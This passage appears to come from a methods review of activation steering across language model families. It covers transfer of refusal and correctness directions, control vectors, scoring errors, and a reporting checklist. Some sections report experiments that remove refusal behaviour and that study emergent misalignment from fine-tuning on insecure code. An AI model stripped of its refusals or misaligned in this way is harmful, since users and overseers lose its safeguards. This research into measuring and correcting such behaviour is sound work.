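Results on overall similarity disagree more sharply. Linear CKA scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same texts, without fitting a map between the models. Halfway through the models, Armstrong and colleagues found an average score of 0.84 overall, 0.82 between families and 0.87 within them. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, reports maximum scores of about 0.2 between families and 0.91 within the Llama family, for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

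The post uses a version of CKA that corrects for an upward bias in small samples. That bias probably doesn't explain the high values in the larger study, because they fell to 0.01 when the researchers paired the texts at random. The choice of texts may matter more, because any competent model would separate questions about law, code and maths. That separation raises the similarity between models even if they represent the questions within each subject differently.

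### How much does a recovery of 102% prove?

For refusal, the result with relevant prompts is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it looks. Suppose two models have nothing in common except that each places harmful requests in one cluster and harmless requests in another. A map fitted on both kinds of request will send each of the source's clusters to its counterpart in the target, because that reduces the prediction error. Each model's refusal direction is the difference between its two clusters, so the map will also send the source's refusal direction to the target's own, which makes high recovery almost guaranteed.

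Mistral 7B's refusal direction may represent harmfulness more than refusal, and the map may have turned it into the direction that triggers refusal in the target. The direction never made Mistral refuse more than about 20% of harmless requests, and the researchers excluded Mistral as a target but kept it as a source. In the test with 16 requests of each kind, 50 of the 500 runs started from Mistral's direction. Only about 15 of the 500 recovered less than 80%, so even if all of those started from Mistral's direction, it must have worked well in other models in most of its runs.

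The mapped controls in this study used only the map fitted on ordinary questions. A stricter control would take an irrelevant direction from the source model and apply the map fitted on data that included the relevant prompts.

The 54% recovery with ordinary questions is better evidence, because that map had no separate sets of harmful and harmless requests to match up. The interval is wide (37% to 70%), but the controls had almost no effect. The similarities between two models on questions about subjects like law and maths are therefore enough to predict a good part of the refusal direction.

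The correctness results are also more convincing than the 102% recovery for refusal. Right and wrong answers don't form obvious clusters, so the map has to match finer differences. Armstrong and colleagues tried to find a correctness direction in the target model itself by taking the direction along which the same unlabelled answers varied most. Its recovery on ARC was −14%, compared with 88% for the carried direction. For refusal, the carried direction had no such advantage, since one built in the target from the same 16 requests of each kind recovered 97%.

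### Evidence against specific transfer

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) found that directions carried from one model to another had large effects, but control directions had similar effects. Syed used insecure code to fine-tune four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed measured one symptom by counting how many replies to 115 prompts contained code or references to insecure code.

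The misalignment direction was the fine-tuned model's average activation at the last layer minus the original model's. Syed subtracted this direction to reduce the symptom. A direction passed the test only if every control vector of the same length had less than half the direction's effect.

| | Native directions | Carried directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the symptom | 4 of 4 models | 6 of 12 pairs |
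| Fewer affected replies, out of 115 | 21 to 51 | 13 to 46 |
| Passed every control | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Syed concludes that directions carried between models by a linear map change behaviour without targeting misalignment. The experiment supports this for the vectors Syed used, but their length is a likely cause. In Llama, random vectors as long as the native direction had almost no effect. Random vectors as long as the direction carried from Qwen had at least half of that direction's effect, a reduction of 23 replies or more. Both sets were random, so the second was probably much longer. The carried direction could have targeted misalignment at a lower strength. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving carried and native directions the same length.

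Where Syed added the vectors may also matter. Syed changed only the last token of the prompt, at the last layer, where the vector can directly affect only the first token of the reply. Almost any strong disturbance there might change how the reply begins and so stop it from starting with code. Syed also fitted the maps on only the 115 test prompts. Fitting on so few prompts could make a carried direction inaccurate, but it wouldn't explain why random vectors worked.

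Agarwal's *Cross-architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) has a more favourable but inconclusive result. According to Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal's study covers all 20 ordered pairs of five models and reports a win rate of 71.0% for directions carried over from another model and 68.0% for a model's own directions. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and five models are too few to detect a small advantage for either type.

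The baseline win rate was 65.7%, so native steering added only 2.3 points. If that baseline is the unsteered model, recovery would be 5.3/2.3, or 230%. That figure would mean little because recovery becomes unstable when the native effect is small.

Agarwal also found that transfer worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such decline for refusal. Their two smallest targets, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, had recoveries of 97% and 102% when the map included relevant prompts. Differences in the concepts tested or in the texts used for the maps could explain the disagreement.

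*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that the success of transferring refusal steering from one model to another varies widely with the pair of models and with how the map between their activations is fitted. In contrast, *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compared ten behaviours in five model families and found closely aligned directions across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi.

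High cosine similarity to a model's own direction does not guarantee that a transferred direction will steer the model strongly. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transferred emotion vectors from other models to Gemma 3 12B. Vectors from single models had similarities of 0.70 to 0.75 with Gemma's own, while a vector that combined several models had a similarity of only 0.63 but steered Gemma more strongly.

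### Stitching models of the same family

Another way to test a map is model stitching. The researcher runs a text through the early layers of model A, maps the activations into model B, and has B's later layers predict the next word. If B still predicts well, the map has preserved most of the information those layers use.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the activations of paired Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models. They fitted both directions at once, with a penalty to make each map undo the other. Mapping activations from the smaller model to the larger one raised the larger model's prediction loss by 11% in GPT-2, 27% in Pythia and 39% in Gemma. Mapping from Gemma 2 9B to 2B raised the smaller model's loss by only 8%. The smaller model seems to lack some of the information that the larger one uses.

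They also transferred sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split activations into thousands of features. A transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but starting training from it saved 30% to 50% of the compute. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

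Steering vectors also transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues moved vectors between the two Gemma models to make them answer in another European language. The transferred vectors worked almost as well as native ones for some languages and hardly at all for others. More common languages tended to transfer better, which may be because the researchers fitted the maps on general internet text, which contains little of the rarer languages. If so, even two models from one family can appear not to share a direction because the map was fitted on unsuitable text.

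All of these pairs share a family and a tokenizer, so they provide no direct evidence about transfer between families.

### What transfer can and can't explain

If many models have corresponding directions for refusal, much of the variation in steering must come from how researchers find a direction and how strongly and where they add it. The refusal experiments fit this account. Directions transferred between models worked in ten target models, but only after the researchers chose a strength for each target and moved to a later layer for Qwen2.5 72B. If they had used one strength and one layer throughout, the same directions would have looked much less universal.

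In Vitenko's experiment on making reasoning models check their work less, a direction from Qwen3 1.7B, mapped into the 8B model, shortened the larger model's reasoning by 31.9%. A difference of means computed in the 8B model itself shortened it by 26.7%, and a random direction put through the same map made the reasoning longer. The 8B model could evidently respond more strongly than it did to its own difference of means, so the problem was finding the direction.

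But models with high recovery can still differ in how steerable they are. Suppose the native direction raises refusals from 2% to 22% in one model and from 2% to 100% in another. If a carried direction matches the native direction's effect in each model, recovery is 100% in both. Recovery divides by the native effect, so it removes the differences in steerability that need explaining.

It also can't be used where the native effect is close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore excluded several targets:

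- Mistral 7B from the refusal tests, because it refused only 9% of harmful requests without steering.
- Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B from ARC, because their native correctness directions gained less than 5 points.
- Gemma 2 27B from refusal removal, because removing its native direction made every answer repetitive. They added this rule after the main run, and including the model would have lowered recovery with relevant prompts from 82% to 75%.

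Because of these exclusions, the averages cover only models in which the native method already works. This is reasonable for measuring transfer, but it leaves out the kind of failure that makes steering results vary most.

Transferring directions into an excluded model could still be informative if the researcher measured the raw effect instead of recovery. A refusal direction from Llama might cause many refusals in Mistral even though Mistral's own direction caused few. The problem would then be Mistral's own direction, as it was with the native vectors of some base models whose performance Davidson and colleagues improved with vectors from their post-trained versions. If directions from every other model also failed at all layers and strengths, it would be more likely that Mistral's later layers don't turn such a direction into a refusal.

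## What must a report contain for a cross-model claim to be credible?

To show that a technique works across model families, a researcher needs a sound scoring method, controls and baselines in every model, and a comparable search for settings in each. The margin of error should also reflect the number of families, because several models from one family may provide little more evidence than one. Published studies have had problems with each of these requirements. No existing protocol covers them all, so the checklist at the end combines proposals from several groups.

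### A scoring error can look like generalisation

The original DoLa study reported that the method raised Llama 1 7B's MC2 score on TruthfulQA from 0.41 to 0.64. When Da Silva and colleagues computed the probabilities correctly, the score with DoLa was 0.52, so the gain was about half as large. Reaching 0.52 also required a different cutoff for unlikely tokens. With the original study's cutoff, the corrected score was 0.44.

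The error affected answers of more than one token. DoLa gives each token the score log(q_L/q_P), and a softmax should turn these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The original study skipped the softmax and added up the raw scores, which were all above zero, so each extra token raised an answer's total. If every token scores 2, a five-token answer gets 10 and an eight-token answer gets 16, regardless of content. The right answer is also the longest on several TruthfulQA questions, so this bias raised the TruthfulQA score.

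Da Silva and colleagues produced nearly the same gain without DoLa. They shifted Llama 1's ordinary logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. MC2 rose to 0.615, compared with 0.618 for DoLa under the faulty scoring.

The faulty scoring would also have made DoLa look like a general method. With it, DoLa beat normal decoding on MC2 in eight of the ten models. With correct scoring, only Llama 1 and Pythia gained more than 0.02. Testing more models doesn't help if the same scoring error affects all the results, and agreement between them can make a false result more convincing.

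A simple check would have caught the problem. Adding a constant c to every logit should change nothing, because

softmax(x + c) = softmax(x)

A score that changes when a researcher does this to an unsteered model can't be measuring probability.

Written answers usually need a judge, which can also be wrong. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters. The judge's agreement with the raters was 0.562 on a scale from 0 to 1 (macro-F1), below the preset minimum of 0.80, so the paper based its main conclusions on the human ratings.

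Their results also show that the choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. They steered Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to correct users' factual mistakes instead of agreeing with them. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. A vector that only makes a model contradict people would improve answers to the first prompt but worsen answers to the second. Qwen passed this test on one of two automatic scores, while DeepSeek failed on both. When people rated the models' written answers, DeepSeek passed and Qwen failed. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points, and Qwen's by less than 2.

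### Three kinds of control direction

A steered model may change because the vector represents the intended behaviour, or because any strong disturbance would have changed it. Syed's transferred directions did no better than random vectors of the same length. Luo and colleagues compare the real vector with three kinds of control ("null directions"). They adjust the strength of each one until it changes the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of roughly 0.1). This makes the controls disturb the model about as much as the real vector does, which matching their lengths would not guarantee.

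The table describes each kind and gives the result for a CAA vector meant to reduce flattery in Qwen3 14B.

| Null direction | How to make it | Explanation it helps to rule out | Draws that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | choose every entry at random | any disturbance this large would work | 0 of 320 |
| PCA subspace | mix at random the eight directions along which activations vary most | any push along the main directions of variation would work | 0 of 320 |
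| Sign-randomised | use the same example pairs, but swap positive and negative at random within each pair | any vector built from these texts would work, whichever examples show the behaviour | 4 of 320 |

If k of B null directions do at least as well as the real vector, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

For the sign-randomised directions, this value is 5/321, or 0.016. Luo and colleagues required a value below 0.01 after correcting for three comparisons, so the vector passed against the first two kinds of random direction but failed against this one. Passing also requires enough draws, because five random directions can never give a value below 1/6, and even with 100 the vector could not have passed this test.

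A vector can be specific and still fail to beat sign-randomised directions. If every pair of examples differed in exactly the same way, swapping signs would only reproduce the real direction or its opposite. In Qwen, a quarter of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it were all above 0.80. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with consistent differences tend to be the easiest to steer, so this control may be least informative where steering works best. It could also be a stricter test in one model than in another. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cosine similarities, which can be computed from stored activations without running the model again.

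Isotropic directions have the opposite weakness, because they are nearly at right angles to the real vector. In Qwen they still had 26% of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3 had 73%. If a vector beats isotropic directions, its direction matters, but many other directions might work nearly as well.

A negative result needs a positive control, meaning an intervention that should pass if the test works. Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed against all three kinds of null direction in both Qwen and DeepSeek, so their test was strict but possible to pass.

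### Prompts as a baseline, and side effects

Steering may have a specific effect and still be worse than prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using up to 500 concepts. Nineteen of the methods change activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the weights. They measured how clearly answers expressed a concept, and combined eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusal and social bias.

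No activation steering method beat the better of the two prompting methods in either model on the trade-off between expressing the concept and limiting side effects. Some expressed the concept more strongly, but always with larger side effects. These results are for English prompts on Gemma 2 2B, each on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts its strength at each token.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
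|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Both models come from Google, so the study can't show whether prompting would also do best in other families. Prompts may be unusually hard to beat on Google's models, since in the personality experiments of Blas and colleagues, only Gemma 3 models did better with prompting than with steering. Each family therefore needs its own comparison of prompting and steering.

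Steering can have opposite side effects in different models. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured nine areas of safety. Steering against one kind of hallucination reduced it in Gemma and Llama, but made Gemma agree more with left-leaning political statements and Llama more with right-leaning ones. Across the models, the shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. Averaging these shifts would have hidden most of the difference. Removing refusals also badly damaged Llama's moral judgments but had little effect on Qwen's.

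The intended effects varied too. Two methods reduced unsupported factual claims considerably in Llama, but no method reduced them much in Gemma or Qwen. Siu and colleagues conclude that results depend on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so a ranking of methods from one model may not hold in another.

### A fair search in every model

As the function-vector results showed, a method needs tuning in each new model. But tuning it more in one model than in another can also create differences, because a longer search is more likely to find a good result by chance.

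Suppose that every setting gives a true accuracy of 50%, and that the researcher tests each one on 50 questions. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of 4 settings would appear to score about 57% on average, and the best of 64 about 67%. A model with the longer search would therefore seem 9 points better for no real reason. Settings tested on the same questions have related errors, so the actual bias is usually smaller. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes it.

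Researchers should test the same number of settings on each model, and those settings should cover comparable parts of each model's usable range. Pinto needed strengths of up to 4,096 for Gemma 3 12B, while the highest strengths for the other models were between 13 and 77. A shared grid should therefore use relative strengths, and researchers should extend it whenever the best result lies at its edge.

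The choice of layer needs the same care. For every single-layer method, Yang and colleagues steered both Gemma models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Siu and colleagues searched between 25% and 80% of each model's depth, although their whole-number steering strengths may have been too coarse for some models. A search that stopped at half depth would have missed the refusal direction in Qwen2.5 72B.

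The report should also list every model the researchers tried, including those they dropped. If steering moves a behaviour by 40 points in six models and not at all in the other four, the average effect is 24 points. Leaving out the four failures raises it to 40. Armstrong and colleagues give the rule behind each exclusion, and for a model they removed after the main run, they report the average with and without it.

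### Potency and efficacy are different quantities

In pharmacology, potency describes how much of a drug is needed to produce an effect, and efficacy is the largest effect it can produce. Steering vectors have both properties too. A simple curve for the effect E at relative strength r is

E(r) = E_max · r / (r₅₀ + r)

where E_max is the largest possible effect (efficacy) and r₅₀ is the strength that produces half of it. A lower r₅₀ means higher potency.

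Suppose that model A has a maximum effect (E_max) of 80 points and reaches half of it at a strength (r₅₀) of 0.4. At that strength, A's effect is 40 points and model B's is 20. The ratio of 0.5 doesn't explain why B responds less. B might have a maximum of 40 and the same r₅₀ as A, or it could have the same maximum as A and need three times the strength to reach half of it.

| Relative strength | Model A | B with E_max = 40, r₅₀ = 0.4 | B with E_max = 80, r₅₀ = 1.2 |
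|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 30 | 40 |

The two versions of B agree at 0.4 and differ elsewhere. A stronger vector could raise the second version well above 40 points, but no vector strength could raise the first that high.

Pinto found this problem in real measurements of how each model responds to steering in ordinary chat and as an agent that uses tools. In all five cases that could be scored, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.88 to 0.59 in OLMo 2 7B. At one particular strength each, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had almost the same ratio (1.00 and 1.04). Yet to reach half its maximum effect, Llama needed 21% more strength as an agent than in chat, while Qwen needed 37% less. A ratio between two models at a single strength would be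 just as hard to interpret.

Pinto fits a curve only if the experiment tests at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range and fall on both sides of the halfway point. Only 1 of the 25 pairs of curves from an earlier study met this rule.

Even a full curve of effect against steering strength can mislead if the model's answers become incoherent. When Pinto steered OLMo 2 7B, acting as an agent, towards refusal, the measured effect rose to nearly its maximum at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because the answers had become incoherent. The fitted curve placed the halfway point at 37, in the middle of this drop. That result would have been the study's largest increase in required strength, but Pinto excluded it and explained why. Reports should therefore define efficacy as the largest effect within the range of strengths where answers stay coherent.

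### How many independent results does a study have?

The unit of analysis is whatever a study counts as one independent observation. A study can use a thousand questions to measure one model's response very precisely and still have no evidence about other models. Results from four models in one family may provide little evidence about a fifth model from a different family.

Suppose that a method has these effects, in percentage points, on two models from each of three families:

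| Family | First model | Second model | Family mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| B | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 11 |

The average is 29.7 either way. A 95% interval for it is

mean ± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the observations, n is their number, and t is a multiplier that grows when n is small.

- Treating the six models as independent gives 29.7 ± 2.57 × 14.6 / √6, or about 14 to 45.
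- Using the three family means gives 29.7 ± 4.30 × 16.3 / √3, or about −11 to 70.

The first interval suggests a clear benefit in general, while the second includes negative averages. The method plainly had an effect on these six models, but the second interval shows that three families, one of them very different from the other two, are too few to estimate the average for families in general. Both intervals also assume that the observations are roughly a random sample, which a handful of popular open models is not.

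How much a second model from the same family adds depends on how similar the family's members are. The effective number of models is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family. In the example ρ is about 0.99, so the six models are worth about three. If ρ were 0, they would be worth six.

The true ρ probably depends on what the researcher measures. Siu and colleagues found that the best methods were mostly the same across three sizes of Qwen2.5 but differed between families. By contrast, the strength needed for refusal varied widely within the Gemma 2 family. A report can give both intervals and the result for every model, so readers don't have to accept one assumption about ρ.

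Adding families usually helps more than adding sizes. If five family means had the same spread as these three, the margin would shrink from 40 points to 20, even with only one model per family. The researcher must also decide which models count as separate families, since some models with different names, such as Zephyr and Mixtral, share an origin.

### Leaving out a family, and resampling models

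Leave-one-family-out testing checks whether a result predicts what will happen in a new family. The researcher sets one family aside, chooses all settings and fits any predictor using only the other families, and tests those settings and any predictor on the family left out. The researcher repeats this for every family.

In the example, the average of A and B predicts 39 points for family C, which is 28 too high. The predictions for A and B are 17 and 11 points too low. Leaving out one model at a time would be a much easier test, because the other model from the same family could serve as the prediction, with an error of only 2 points each time. A method for predicting steerability could therefore do very well on new models from families it has already seen and still fail on new families.

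The same procedure shows how much a conclusion depends on one family. Without C, the average effect in the example rises from 30 to 39. Pinto ran a similar check by leaving out single models. Gemma 3 12B accounted for 93% of the measured disagreement between models, largely because its raw strengths were much higher. The remaining models still differed without Gemma, but in two of the five repeats the data were too weak for a firm conclusion.

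For steering, a report should give results for each held-out model family, both with the settings chosen on the other families and with settings tuned on that family. If results are good only with the tuned settings, the method works on that family but its original settings don't carry over.

Studies of transfer between models need another precaution, because the pairs of models they test are not independent. Armstrong and colleagues tested the refusal direction on 100 pairs, but most of their models appear in 19 of those pairs, so one unusual model may make all 19 results unusual.

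They dealt with this by resampling models. They repeatedly drew models at random, with replacement, and weighted each pair by how often its two models came up. If a model wasn't drawn, all of its pairs dropped out. The spread of the resulting averages gave the interval. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, recovery averaged 54%. Resampling pairs gave an interval of 47% to 59%, while resampling models gave 37% to 70%, which is almost three times as wide.

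Resampling whole families would be stricter still, but it makes the interval too narrow when there are only a few. With the three families above, one in 27 draws picks only family A and one in 27 picks only family C, so the 95% interval runs from 11 to 41. That is far narrower than the formula's −11 to 70, because resampling can't produce a value outside the observed range. With so few families, it is better to show each family's result and make no precise claim about families in general.

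### What this costs

Few small research groups could meet every requirement. Da Silva and colleagues used about 1,050 GPU hours for their function-vector experiments. For a small model, building the vector took 40 minutes per task, and searching for settings took another 90. Luo and colleagues tested 960 null directions on one layer of one model, so repeating the test on one layer in each of six models would require 5,760.

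Measuring side effects broadly takes even more work. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) generated about 128,000 answers per model and scored each one on 67 behaviours. They also had a second judge from another model family rescore a sample. They compared effect sizes only within each model because the usable steering strengths differed so much between models.

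Good work is still possible on modest hardware. Armstrong and colleagues ran all eleven models on two 48-gigabyte GPUs, although they had to compress the two largest. A small group can save effort by testing one medium-sized model from each of several families instead of many sizes of one, and it could run isotropic controls on every model but the other two kinds on only a few. If groups share their code, prompts and activations, others can add more families later.

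Above all, researchers can limit their claims to what they tested. A careful result on two models is useful, and reviewers who demand ten model families would mostly exclude groups with little computing power. The stronger requirements should apply only to papers that claim a method works across families in general.

### A checklist

Earlier work proposed most of these items. Luo and colleagues propose a six-step protocol that includes equal disturbance, null directions and positive controls, and they credit Pres and colleagues, who called for explicit baselines and tests closer to real use in 2024. Yang and colleagues compare methods across a range of strengths, and Pinto adds the rules for fitting curves. Da Silva and colleagues argue for testing many models and tasks, and Armstrong and colleagues argue for resampling models. None of them proposes the division into two levels or the use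 of families as the unit.

The minimum for "works on these models":

1. Check the scoring code on unsteered models, and check any automatic judge against human ratings.
2. In every model, compare the vector with enough random directions that disturb the model equally.
3. Compare steering with the unsteered model and with a well-written prompt.
4. Give every model and baseline an equal search, and choose settings on different data from the final test.
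5. Report relative strengths and results at several depths.
6. Test at least five strengths, and report both the strength needed and the largest effect with coherent text.
7. Report side effects for each model separately.
8. List every model tried, with the reason for each exclusion and the result with that model included where possible.

The extra evidence for "works across families":

9. Test at least five families from different developers, count derived models with their parents, and give an interval that treats families as the unit.
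10. Leave out each family in turn, and report its results with the other families' settings and with its own.
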